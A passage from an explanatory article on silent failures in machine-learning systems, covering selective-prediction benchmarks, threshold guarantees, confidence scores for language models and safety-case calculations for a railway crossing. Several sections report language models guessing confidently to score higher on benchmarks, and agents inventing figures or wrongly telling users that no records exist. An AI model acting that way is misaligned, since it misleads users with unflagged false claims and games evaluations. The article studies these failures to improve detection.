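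| DeepGamblers | 10.1% | 8.9% | 0.54% | 8.9% | 0.4% | 21.8% |
| DeVries and Taylor | 9.6% | 10.0% | 0.52% | 9.8% | 3.4% | 28.2% |

Jaeger and colleagues concluded that no published method beat the softmax baseline across a realistic range of shifts. Their baseline includes the dropout version, which did better than the plain score in five of these six columns. Some methods did beat it on individual datasets, as ConfidNet did on tissue slides, but ConfidNet's AURC on wildlife images was more than twice that of the softmax score. The conclusion also held when Traub and colleagues repeated the comparison with AUGRC instead of AURC. No score consistently beat softmax, and dropout improved it in most settings.

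The shift usually made much more difference than the choice of detector. Corruption raised the AURC of the plain softmax score on CIFAR-10 from 0.56% to 9.3%, mostly because the classifier's accuracy fell from 94.3% to 72.8%. No detector in the table came close to offsetting that increase.

Distance-based detection did best on images from new categories. With a more modern network trained on house numbers, the Mahalanobis distance lowered AURC from 14.7% to 12.4% when the test included digits missing from the training data. But it made results worse on unfamiliar subtypes of known objects, raising AURC from 10.5% to 15.9%. The crossing needs both kinds of detection because the model must still recognise a new type of lorry as a vehicle.

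Bungert and colleagues ran a similar benchmark on four biomedical tasks. They corrupted images, held back data from particular clinics or laboratory batches, and held back particular types of disease. With the top softmax score, AURC was as follows:

| Task | No shift | Corrupted images | New clinic or batch | Unseen disease type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 15.3% | 18.6% | 23.1% | Not tested |
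| Skin lesions | 0.544% | 0.913% | 0.799% | 49.3% |
| Cell microscopy | 13.3% | 55.6% | 32.4% | Not tested |
| Lung nodules | 6.69% | 8.18% | Not tested | 12.1% |

The skin classifier sorts lesions into benign and malignant. Averaged over all thresholds, about half of its accepted predictions on unseen lesion types were wrong. The error rate at any one threshold could differ from this average, but a stricter threshold probably would not have solved the problem. Even the best of the nine scores had an AURC of 45.5%. A hospital that had tested only on familiar lesion types would have measured an AURC of 0.544%.

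None of the nine scores reliably prevented silent failures in these tests. A score's results could reverse between two versions of the same shift. DeVries and Taylor's method did best on skin images from one held-out clinic and poorly on those from another. On chest X-rays, dropout helped with brightened images and hurt with darkened ones. A developer therefore can't assume that a score with a good average result will suit a particular site.

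In the skin results, dropout's scores match those of the plain softmax score to three digits in all four conditions. This would be unlikely if the repeated runs had differed, so dropout probably had no effect on that classifier. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether dropout would help.

### How much CANARY improves on softmax

CANARY is a more recent attempt to beat the softmax baseline. Shin and Kim tested it on five ImageNet classifiers, each under 77 shifts, and compared it with 19 other scores. They measured the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) minus the lowest value possible at each classifier's accuracy. In 382 of the 385 combinations, the result for CANARY was no higher than for softmax alone. When CANARY did worse, it lost at most 0.0002 in AUC. Several pure distance detectors did far worse than softmax on some classifiers. One that uses the nearest training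 images had an AUC of 0.49 on ViT-B/16, slightly below what random scores would achieve.

The gains are also small.

| Classifier | AUC, softmax | AUC, CANARY | AUGRC, softmax | AUGRC, CANARY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.8537 | 0.8545 | 9.82% | 9.80% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.8531 | 0.8576 | 9.61% | 9.51% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.8318 | 0.8406 | 15.53% | 15.33% |

On average over thresholds, CANARY prevents about 2 of the roughly 155 silent failures that EfficientNet-B4 would otherwise have per 1,000 images. With ViT-B/16, it prevents about 0.2 per 1,000. Shin and Kim found that the gain is larger where the softmax score is weaker. They compared two versions of ViT-B/16 that differed only in their final training, and the one with the weaker softmax score gained 0.42 percentage points of AUC, while the other gained 0.08. Developers can therefore predict the benefit from how well the softmax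 score performs on ordinary test images.

The result of 382 out of 385 is less impressive than it sounds because the combinations are far from independent. For each classifier, 75 of the 77 shifts are artificial corruptions of the same set of images, and only two are natural collections. CANARY's developers also ran these tests themselves. But the method takes about 50 microseconds per image and needs no retraining, so there is little reason not to try it, although it would not change the safety argument at the crossing much.

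### Bounding the silent failures at the crossing

The 6 silent failures in 2,000 images give a measured rate of 0.30%, but the one-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson upper bound is about 0.59%, nearly twice as high. The same bound on selective risk, with 6 errors in 1,800 accepted predictions, is about 0.66%.

Developers often report the share of errors that a detector catches, such as 14 of 20, or 70%. This estimate is based on only 20 errors, no matter how many correct predictions the test contains. Its 95% lower confidence bound is about 49%, so the detector may miss about half of all errors.

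The silent failure rate equals the error rate multiplied by the share of errors missed, and the measured values multiply correctly to 1.0% × 30% = 0.30%. Multiplying the bounds gives a much looser result:

1.45% × 51% ≈ 0.74%

The product of the two bounds assumes that the test, by chance, both understated the error rate and overstated the share of errors caught. Its confidence level is also below 95%, because either bound can be wrong. Computing each bound at 97.5% confidence, as with the day and night error rates, raises the product to about 0.84%. Counting silent failures directly avoids both problems.

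Multiplying the two figures makes sense when they come from different tests. Suppose the developers collect 200 errors in a special test and the threshold catches 140 of them. With both bounds at 97.5% confidence, the product falls to about 0.57%, slightly lower than the bound from the direct count. But this works only if the threshold catches the collected errors as often as it would catch errors in use, and errors from staged scenes may be easier or harder to catch.

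The railway's main concern is an unflagged "clear" when something is on the tracks. The classifier called 3 of the 300 occupied images "clear". If the threshold flagged two of those, one silent failure would remain, a measured rate of 0.33% of occupied images. But the upper bound on the true rate would be about 1.6%, which is far too high for a crossing.

### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

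The bound of 0.59% applies if the developers fixed the threshold before looking at the test images. If they tried ten thresholds on the same 2,000 images and kept the best one, they need the same correction as for trying several versions of the classifier, which raises the bound to about 0.78%. If they instead chose the threshold on half of the images and found 3 silent failures in the other 1,000, the bound would also be about 0.78%.

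Geifman and El-Yaniv turned this correction into a search for the threshold that accepts the most images within a given selective risk:

1. The developers fix a target for selective risk and an acceptable chance that the guarantee fails.
2. They sort the labelled images by confidence and start with a threshold in the middle.
3. They count the errors among the accepted images and compute the exact binomial upper bound, after dividing the acceptable chance of failure by the number of steps in the search.
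4. If the bound is below the target, they try a looser threshold, and otherwise a stricter one.

Each step halves the remaining range, so 2,000 images need 11 steps. The guarantee covers all 11 thresholds at once, including the one where the search ends. The guarantee holds even with a poor confidence score, but the search may then flag nearly everything or never reach the target.

On ImageNet, the method guaranteed with 99.9% confidence that the correct category would be among the classifier's top five guesses for 98% of accepted images. It accepted almost 60% of images.

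The developers can avoid the correction if they set a target for the silent failure rate instead of selective risk. The silent failure rate never rises as the threshold gets stricter, so they can choose the loosest threshold whose ordinary 95% bound is within the target. The true rate at that threshold can exceed the target only if the bound is too low at the strictest threshold whose true rate exceeds the target, which happens in at most 5% of tests. With a target of 0.6%, they could allow 6 silent failures in 2,000 images, however many thresholds they looked at.

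Conformal risk control offers a weaker guarantee in exchange for a looser threshold. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) proves it for any bounded loss that never rises as the setting gets stricter. If the loss is 1 for a silent failure and 0 for everything else, the rule is to take the loosest threshold for which:

(silent failures + 1)/(number of images + 1) ≤ target

With 6 silent failures in 2,000 images, this allows a target of 0.35%. The target is lower than the 95% bound of 0.59% because it limits only the average rate. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states that this average is taken over the labelled data used to set the threshold as well as over the new case. If many railways each set a threshold in this way, their average silent failure rate would be at most 0.35%, but about 45% of them could have a higher rate. A safety case for one crossing therefore needs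 the 95% bound.

Selective risk doesn't meet the condition, since it can rise as the threshold gets stricter. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes a fix that replaces each loss with the largest value it takes at that setting or any stricter one. This restores the guarantee but makes the method more conservative. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the guarantee depends on stability, meaning roughly that leaving out one case hardly affects the rule's result. Using a loss that never rises is only one way to get stability.

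### How the guarantee breaks

All these guarantees assume that the labelled images and the images in use come from the same population. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method also assumes that the images are sampled independently. Conformal risk control needs only exchangeability, meaning that the labelled images and the new one are equally likely to appear in any order. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) notes that real data may violate even this weaker assumption.

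If silent failures cluster within video clips as strongly as the errors in the earlier example, the 2,000 images count as about 540 independent images, and the bound rises from 0.59% to about 1.1%.

A change in the mix of images can do as much damage. Suppose 2 of the 6 silent failures were among the 1,800 day images and 4 were among the 200 night images, giving rates of 0.11% and 2.0%. With equal numbers of day and night images, the silent failure rate would be 1.06%, well above the bound the developers had correctly computed from their test.

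Jaeger and colleagues tried Geifman and El-Yaniv's method on CIFAR-100 with a target selective risk of 15%. The guarantee held on ordinary test images but began to fail as the images were corrupted more strongly. Thresholds chosen with a smaller acceptable chance of failure held under stronger corruption because they started with a larger margin. Developers could therefore choose a stricter threshold as a precaution, but they can't compute how much stricter it has to be for a shift they haven't measured.

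### The price in false alarms

Geifman and El-Yaniv's results on CIFAR-10 show how the price of a stricter threshold grows. Their classifier was wrong on 6.46% of images. Combining that figure with their reported coverage and selective risk gives these approximate numbers per 1,000 images:

| Target selective risk | Flagged | Errors caught | False alarms | Silent failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40 | 18 | 22 | 47 |
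| 3% | 103 | 41 | 62 | 23 |
| 2% | 153 | 52 | 101 | 13 |
| 1% | 214 | 57 | 157 | 7 |

Lowering the silent failure rate from 5% to 3% adds fewer than 2 false alarms for every silent failure prevented, while lowering it from 2% to 1% adds about 10. The first flags fall on images the classifier often gets wrong, and later ones increasingly fall on images it nearly always gets right.

The crossing classifier makes fewer errors, so preventing each further silent failure takes many more flags. Flagging 1,000 of the 2,000 images instead of 200 would cut the silent failures from 6 to 3, which takes 267 extra flags per silent failure prevented. By Chow's reasoning, the extra flags are worthwhile if a silent failure is 1,000 times as bad as a flag, but not if it is 100 times as bad. The figure of 267 is uncertain because it rests on only 3 prevented failures, and its 95% interval runs from about 90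 to 1,300.

With 100 trains a day, the stricter threshold would flag about 50 images a day instead of about 10. If each flag stops a train, the railway would probably abandon the system. If each flag goes to a signaller, the benefit depends on whether the signaller stays attentive. Suppose the signaller overlooks 5% of the 14 flagged errors under the original threshold, but 20% of the 17 under the stricter one, because nearly all the flags are now false alarms. In total, 6.7 errors would then get through under the original threshold and 6.4 under the stricter one, so the extra flags would barely reduce the number of errors.

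## How language models and agents fail silently

The crossing classifier chooses between two outputs, so a single softmax score covers its whole prediction. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Softmax gives a probability for each token, but not for the claim the tokens make together, so developers who want to flag doubtful answers need another way to score confidence.

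### Confidence scores for text

The way to estimate a model's confidence in an answer that takes the least compute is to multiply the token probabilities, which gives the probability of that exact wording. Suppose someone asks a model what year a railway installed a crossing barrier. The model gives "In 1987" a probability of 45%, "1987" 35% and "In 1991" 20%. The likeliest wording scores only 45%, although the two wordings that mean 1987 total 80%. Long answers also score low whatever their content, since ten tokens at 95% each come to 60% and forty come to 13%. Averaging over the tokens fixes the length problem, but the average can stay high despite one doubtful date if the answer has many other words with high probabilities.

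Later training can also distort a model's probabilities. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints plots showing that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after it was first trained to predict text, and less so after reinforcement learning.

Another option is to ask the model how sure it is. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, ask the model in a separate conversation whether it knows the answer, so that no earlier answer can influence the reply. They also compute a graded score, P(Yes)/(P(Yes) + P(No)), from the probabilities of the "Yes" and "No" tokens. If "Yes" has a probability of 60% and "No" 20%, the score is 75%.

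Developers can also catch some errors by asking the same question several times and comparing the answers. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the right date is in the autumn. Comparing the answers would have caught this error, but it can't catch one that the model repeats every time.

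Finally, developers can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal activity whether its answer is right. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier work that found information about correctness in this activity. But probes don't always work. Those that Donnelly and colleagues used to predict something else, whether a model had recognized a test, didn't consistently beat chance.

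| Signal | Extra cost per answer | What the developer needs | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Almost none | Access to the probabilities | Wrong answers in likely wording |
| Stated confidence | One short call | Text output only | Errors on questions the model claims to know |
| Agreement between answers | At least one more full answer, plus a comparison | Text output only | Errors that the model repeats |
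| Probe | Almost none | Access to internal activity, labelled answers, retraining for each new model | Errors unlike those in the probe's training data |

Park and colleagues' results show how well stated confidence works on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short answers. If "no" counts as a flag, their figures convert into the usual measures:

| Model | Error rate | Coverage | Selective risk | Silent failure rate | Errors flagged |
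|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 14.8% | 92.6% | 12.25% | 11.3% | 23% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.3% | 96.3% | 6.72% | 6.5% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.8% | 82.2% | 4.35% | 3.6% | 47% |

Claude flagged nearly half of its errors, but 82% of the answers it flagged were correct. Park and colleagues separate this willingness to say "no" from the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. They take the share of right answers and the share of wrong answers that received a "yes", convert both to positions on a bell curve and subtract the second from the first. For GPT 5.2, the shares are 95.3% and 76.8%, which gives 1.67 − 0.73 = 0.94. Claude scores 0.95 and Gemini 0.68, so GPT 5.2 and Claude are about equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones. Claude has fewer silent failures because it makes less than half as many errors as GPT 5.2 and says "no" more readily. If GPT 5.2 had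 said "yes" to only 53% of its wrong answers, as Claude did, its silent failure rate would still have been about 7.8%.

The graded score was weak in small open models. In Qwen2.5 3B, it ranked a right answer above a wrong one in only 60% of pairs. Park and colleagues then trained five such models with a reward for both correct answers and correct self-assessments. Selective risk in Qwen2.5 3B fell from 54% to 30%, but its share of "yes" self-assessments rose from 18% to 51% of questions, so its silent failure rate rose from 9.9% to 15.3%. The rate rose in four of the five models. The training made a "yes" more reliable, but a developer who wants fewer silent failures would still have to set a stricter threshold.

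### Why scoring rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues trace confident wrong answers to two causes, the first of which operates before anyone scores the model. Assume that the training text contains no errors. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible wrong ones, with |V| and |E| their sizes. Anyone can use the model as a classifier that labels a statement valid if the model would write it with a probability above 1/|E|. Test this classifier on a mixture, half of it training text and half random wrong statements. Then:

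Share of wrong statements the model writes ≥ 2 × classifier's error rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ is a calibration gap, the difference between the share of training text above the cut-off and the share of the model's own text above it. The main step in the proof is that if a tenth of all wrong statements lie above the cut-off, they make up more than a tenth of the model's output, because each has a probability of more than 1/|E|. A model that can't distinguish valid statements from wrong ones must therefore generate wrong ones, unless it is badly calibrated.

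Birthdays are the standard example, because no pattern predicts them. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model at this stage to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The number of facts that appear once indicates how many others never appear at all. The full theorem subtracts several corrections from this figure. The largest is 12 percentage points for a million training examples and 1.5 points for a hundred million.

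OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, says such errors aren't inevitable because later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know" instead. Kalai and colleagues argue that the errors persist because most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth gave partial credit.

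Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. One abstains on the other 40 and scores 60. The other guesses, gets 8 of the 40 right and scores 68, but its 32 wrong answers are not marked as doubtful. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the argument, gives a real example. On SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors.

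The proposed remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. With a penalty of t/(1 − t) and a probability p of being right:

Expected score for answering = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero, the score for abstaining, exactly when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. Answering with an 80% chance of being right then earns 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points on average, and answering with a 70% chance loses 0.2. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for this case, which would put the break-even point at two thirds, but its formula gives 3.) This is Chow's rule with a flag penalized a quarter as much as an error. In the two-model example, the model that abstains would still score 60, and the one that guesses would score 68 − 96 = −28.

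Kalai and colleagues want these penalties for wrong answers added to the benchmarks that developers already compete on, because a separate test for false claims has little influence when every other ranking rewards guessing. They also want the penalty stated, because one model can then score best at every confidence threshold. If the threshold is hidden, a model that answers less often scores best at some thresholds and one that answers more often scores best at others.

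### Objections to the argument

The mathematics shows what the scores reward, but not how much of the guessing in finished models they cause. Developers choose their own training rewards, so they could penalize wrong answers in training even if public rankings don't. Kalai and colleagues would reply that a model trained this way would rank lower, and that rankings influence which models developers choose. That is plausible, but neither paper measures the effect. Three of the four researchers did this work at OpenAI, which may prefer to blame shared benchmarks rather than its own training.

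A stated penalty for wrong answers also works only if the model can accurately estimate its chance of being right. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, and a model is right on 60% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. Its confidence implies an average gain of 0.2 points for each of these answers, but it actually loses an average of 0.6.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that three categories (right, wrong and "I don't know") are crude. A date that is one day off counts the same as a dangerous dose. Long answers are also a problem. A biography with 20 independent claims, each 98% likely to be right, has a 33% chance of containing an error. At a confidence threshold of t = 0.75, the model should refuse to write it, even though nearly every claim would be true. Language models also grade several of the benchmarks, and a weak grader may accept a confident guess.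 These problems seem to be reasons to choose penalties carefully, since the present scheme handles these cases no better.

### Tests with stated penalties

The 2026 paper tested the proposal on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Kalai and colleagues told the models how much credit they would get for abstaining, in amounts equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. All four models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, every model scored below zero and would have done better by never answering.

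At a penalty of L, a negative score means that a model gave fewer than L right answers for each wrong one, so its selective risk is above 1/(1 + L). Each model was therefore wrong on over 25% of the questions it chose to answer at a penalty of 3, and on over 10% at a penalty of 9.

Kalai and colleagues also tested a method in which the model answers twice, a third call judges whether the answers are consistent, and the system abstains if they aren't. Under ordinary scoring this reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. Under scoring with stated penalties for errors, it raised the score of every model at every setting, though at a penalty of zero the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. The experiment shows that the new scoring would favour a method that reduces errors, but whether developers would then build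 more cautious models remains untested.

AA-Omniscience, another test of factual knowledge, reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of the questions a model failed to answer correctly that it answered wrongly instead of abstaining. The website Live in the Future lists rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7, all released in 2026. It puts the accuracy of GPT-5.5 at 57% and that of the other two at about the same. GPT-5.5 was therefore wrong on about 86% × 43% = 37% of all questions, Gemini on about 22% and Claude on about 15%. Although the three models were about equally accurate, only Claude would score above zero with a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer. The table is second-hand and two of its accuracies are approximate, so the order is more reliable than the exact values. All three companies have since released newer models.

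### Agents and faulty tools

Agents can also fail silently when their tools return wrong information. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) put faults into simulated tools for tasks such as booking travel and trading shares. Six models attempted 24 tasks in 1,920 trials, with at most one fault per trial. A "loud" fault produced an explicit error, such as a timeout or a message that the tool was unavailable. A "quiet" fault altered the returned value but kept its format, for example by changing a number by 20% to 60% or dropping an item from a list.

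| What the tool returned | Trials | Agent treated it as a problem | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| An explicit error | 936 | 91.3% | 88.3% to 94.1% |
| A plausible wrong value | 374 | 58.8% | 45.7% to 71.2% |
| A correct result | 306 | 26.8% | 17.8% to 36.5% |

The agents reported a problem in 58.8% of the trials in which the tool returned a wrong value, but also in 26.8% of the trials in which it had worked. Some of the reports after wrong values may therefore be coincidence. If agents raised unrelated complaints just as often after a wrong value, they detected a share x of the wrong values, where 58.8% = 26.8% + 73.2% × x, so x is about 44%.

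Another language model judged from the agent's text whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. The judging model agreed with a human reader on 86% of 92 trials. It would count an agent that changed its approach without comment as having missed the fault, so the real detection rates could be higher.

Kraishan compared three ordinary models with "reasoning" versions from the same families. The reasoning versions, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, treated faults as problems 9.3 percentage points less often, though they changed their next action more often. The two groups reached the expected end state about equally often. An instruction to check every tool result didn't help either. In a test on one model family, detection of wrong values went from 60.6% to 59.6%.

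Wrong values had little effect on the final state of the simulated environment. Runs with a wrong value ended in the same state as a fault-free run of the same model 60.4% of the time, while two fault-free runs matched 63.3% of the time. Kraishan points out that a wrong value the agent only reads can change what it tells the user without changing anything else. A benchmark that checks only the final state would count such a run as a success.

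In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) found similar faults in commercial data services. One service for finding people by job returned 28,417 records for the rank "vp" and none for "vice_president", with no error message. When the query gave the company size in the wrong format, the service ignored that condition and returned 160,884 records, the same number as with no size condition. An agent can't tell from such a response whether the service processed the query correctly.

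Whether the service reported an error depended largely on how its publisher had documented the accepted values. When a schema (a machine-readable description) set the limits, all 111 tests of invalid values produced an error. When the limits appeared only in a sentence for human readers, 44 of 61 invalid values failed silently.

Li and colleagues then gave twelve language models ordinary search tasks. The description of one field, the department a person works in, included only one example of an accepted word. In all 88 attempts, the models chose a word that the service didn't accept. Listing the accepted words in the schema reduced this to 0 of 89 attempts. This is strong evidence that the list fixes the problem for that field, but it doesn't show how common such fields are.

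In 94 complete runs, the agent's last query returned nothing. In 41% of these runs, the agent told the user that no such records existed, and in 28% it did so without caution. In another 12%, it invented a figure, such as 5 to 7 million engineers at US companies. Only 11 of the 94 agents tried a different value, and none recovered. One agent looking for information security staff tried "security", "cybersecurity" and other near-synonyms, but the accepted value was "it".

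A wrong result that looks plausible is harder to notice than an empty one. Li and colleagues had agents request certified pre-owned cars from a service whose description mentioned only "used or new". In all 23 attempts, the agents searched for "used" and got plausible results for the wrong question. The service accepted a code for certified cars, but its description left the code out. The agent experiments covered only three vendors, and the researchers are affiliated with the company through which they accessed the services.

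### Eight weeks of one production system

These experiments show how agents respond to a fault, but not how long a fault goes unnoticed in a working system. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, June 2026) describes 22 incidents over eight weeks in a personal-assistant system with about 40 scheduled jobs. The incidents went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. The system had 4,286 automated tests and 827 other checks, but a person reading the output discovered about 70% of the silent failures.

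In one incident, a malformed character in scraped text made a request fail, and the program saved the error message where it normally stored findings. A language model then read the stored text, wrote an analysis of a nonexistent crisis at the AI company Hugging Face, and sent it to the user as a routine report. Each component worked as designed. The main fix was to send error messages to a separate channel so that they could no longer reach the model as data.

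Wu also examined 15 of the incidents and found that the system's audits could not have fully caught any of them beforehand. New checks afterwards blocked at least half of the failures of the same kind in 13 of the 15 cases. The finding that audits would have fully caught none is less informative than it looks, because Wu included an incident only if the automated indicators had stayed normal while the system was failing. This excluded anything the audits prevented or reported at once. The 70% has the same bias, and the 60-day maximum leaves out failures that nobody has found yet.

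Wu claims that the same kinds of failure will occur in other systems, but not at the same frequencies. That seems right, because all twenty-two incidents come from one installation with one operator and one set of habits. They can show that a failure is possible but not that it is common. There is also no count of all the system's outputs, so a silent failure rate can't be calculated. Wu classified the incidents together with the AI model that helped run the system and draft the paper, without an independent reader.

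### How errors accumulate over a long task

An agent that completes a task in many steps can fail often even if each step is very reliable. If every step has a probability s of a silent error, and the steps are independent, then:

Chance of at least one silent error in n steps = 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

| Silent error rate per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 4.9% |
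| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% | 39% |
| 0.3% | 3.0% | 14% | 26% | 78% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 39% | 63% | 99% |

The crossing classifier's measured silent failure rate is 0.30%, so on a day with 100 images it has about a 26% chance of at least one silent failure. Each such failure affects one train, whereas a wrong value at step 12 of an agent's task can affect everything the agent does afterwards.

To keep the risk of a silent error in a 100-step task below 5%, the error rate per step must be no more than about 0.05%. By the rule of three, showing this would take about 5,800 independent test steps without a silent error.

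Kraishan's figures allow a rough estimate of silent errors from faulty tools. Suppose a tool returns a plausible wrong value in 1% of calls and the agent misses 41% of these. Each call then has a 0.41% chance of a silent error, and 100 calls have a 34% chance of at least one. If the same 1% were explicit errors, of which the agent misses 8.7%, the chance over 100 calls would be 8.3%.

Steps in a real task are rarely independent. If 10% of tasks have a 10% error rate at every step and the other 90% never go wrong, the average rate is still 1% per step. But only about 10% of 100-step tasks contain an error, compared with 63% under independence, because the errors are concentrated in the hard tasks. Whether or not steps are independent, the chance of at least one error can't exceed n × s. For 100 steps at 0.1%, this limit is 10%, close to the 9.5% in the table, so the limit is easier to defend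 when n × s is small. The share of tasks that fail can be lower than the share that contain an error, because some errors do no harm and later steps correct others.

A check after each step lowers s. If silent errors occur in 1% of steps and the check catches 90% of them, the remaining rate is 0.1%, and the risk of at least one silent error over 100 steps falls from 63% to 9.5%. The drawback is again false alarms. A check that wrongly flags 2% of correct steps will interrupt a 100-step task about twice. One that flagged correct steps as often as Kraishan's agents objected to correct results would interrupt it about 27 times.

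A second check that also catches 90% of errors would reduce the risk to 1.0%, but only if the two checks miss different errors. A second copy of the same model may well miss the same ones. Checks that use other information are more promising. For example, a program can compare a query with the schema, or a new account balance with the old balance and the transactions since, without relying on the agent's judgement.

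Checking every tenth step instead takes about a tenth of the work, but an error may affect up to nine more steps before the check catches it. The agent can usually repeat those steps, but payments and emails must be checked before the agent sends them because it can't take them back.

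## How to use the numbers in a safety case

A silent failure at the crossing doesn't have to end in a collision. Something has to be on the tracks when the classifier outputs "clear", and nothing else may stop the train in time. The safety case has to cover that whole sequence, so the developers write down a claim about each part of it:

1. Harm: at most one train in 10 million hits something at the crossing.
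2. Conditions: the figures apply to this crossing, its present traffic and the installed camera, by day and by night.
3. Errors: the classifier rarely outputs "clear" when something is on the tracks.
4. Flags: the threshold flags a known share of those errors.
5. Fallback: a signaller who checks a flagged image nearly always notices the obstacle.
6. Remaining protection: if all this fails, something else usually prevents the collision. The driver may brake in time, for example, or the car may move off.

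### Multiplying the claims

The collision rate is a product in which each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened:

Collisions per train = o × w × [(1 − f) + f × s] × r

Suppose the threshold flagged two of the three occupied images that the classifier called "clear". The factors are then:

| Factor | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| o: the crossing is occupied when a train approaches | 1 in 1,000 | Assumed |
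| w: the classifier outputs "clear", if the crossing is occupied | 1.0% | Measured, 3 of 300 images |
| f: the threshold flags this error | 67% | Measured, 2 of 3 errors |
| s: the signaller overlooks the obstacle, if the threshold flagged the error | 5% | Assumed |
| r: nothing else prevents the collision, if the train proceeds | 10% | Assumed |

An error gets through if nothing flags it or if the signaller approves the flagged image, and the part in square brackets adds these two probabilities. Multiplying the sum by w gives the share of occupied images on which an error gets through, 1.0% × (33.3% + 3.3%) = 0.37%. Multiplying by o and r gives 3.7 collisions per 10 million trains, nearly four times the limit. With 100 trains a day, that is one collision in about 75 years.

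The result looks much worse once the developers allow for the size of the test. Every silent error gets through, and so do 5% of flagged errors, so the rate of errors that get through is 95% of the silent rate plus 5% of the rate of all wrong "clear" outputs. The upper bounds on those two rates, each at 97.5% confidence, are 1.84% and 2.89%. Using these bounds raises the 0.37% to about 1.9%, or one collision in about 14 years.

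This bound covers only the measured factors. A traffic count could replace the assumed value of o fairly quickly, but s and r are harder to measure because each applies only under certain conditions. The signaller's 5% has to apply to images that misled the classifier, such as a dark car at dusk. Those images are probably hard for people too, so a trial with ordinary video would give too low a figure.

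The developers can also work backwards from the limit. With the assumed o and r, errors can get through on no more than 0.1% of occupied images if the limit is to be met. By the rule of three, showing this would take about 3,000 independent occupied images without a failure, instead of the 3 million cases needed to show a rate of one in a million directly. But this reduction depends on the assumptions. If r were 50% instead of 10%, the developers would need 15,000 images.

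### A worked example with stop signs

The most complete published calculation of this kind is in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022). Its example is a car component that detects stop signs on public streets in Germany. The component fails dangerously if it misses a stop sign without giving a warning, and the probability of this must be below 0.2% at 99.99% confidence.

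If the test is the only evidence, the component may miss fewer than 149 signs in 100,000 images. Kläs and colleagues then add four corrections:

1. Use outside the stated conditions. The car may cross into France, or Germany may change its signs. They estimate that this affects 0.05% of cases and assume that the component fails in all of them, since no test can represent everything outside the stated conditions.
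2. Detection of failures. A monitor catches 85 of about 200 missed signs, or 42.5%. The lower bound on this share is about 37% at 95% confidence but only about 30% at 99.99%, so the calculation uses 30%.
3. Detection of use outside the conditions. Half of these cases involve a car that has left Germany, and a satellite position reveals 99% of those. This catches 49.5% of the total.
4. Faulty labels. If 0.1% of labels are wrong, each might hide a missed sign, so the whole 0.1% counts as additional failures.

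The combined formula is:

Dangerous failure rate ≤ (t + l) × (1 − u − d) + u × (1 − v)

Here t is the upper bound from the test, l the share of faulty labels, u the share of use outside the conditions, d the share of failures detected and v the share of outside use detected. (Strictly, d should also be multiplied by 1 − u, but the difference is negligible here.) The highest acceptable t is:

| Evidence included | With correct labels | With 0.1% faulty labels |
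|---|---|---|
| Test only | 0.20% | 0.10% |
| Plus use outside the conditions | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Plus detection of failures | 0.21% | 0.11% |
| Plus detection of outside use | 0.25% | 0.15% |

Faulty labels have the largest effect. In the first row, they lower the acceptable number of missed signs from fewer than 149 to fewer than 64. A label error rate of 0.1% is optimistic compared with Northcutt and colleagues' estimate of at least 3.3% for popular test sets. At 3.3%, even a test with no recorded errors couldn't support the target under this worst-case assumption.

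The example doesn't quite work with its own numbers. If the component missed 200 signs in 100,000 images, the upper bound on the miss rate at 99.99% confidence would be about 0.26%, above even the loosest limit in the table. Directly counting silent failures solves this. The monitor did not detect 115 of the 200 failures, which gives an upper bound of 0.16%. Adding 0.025% for undetected use outside the conditions gives about 0.19%, so the component would meet the target if the labels were correct.

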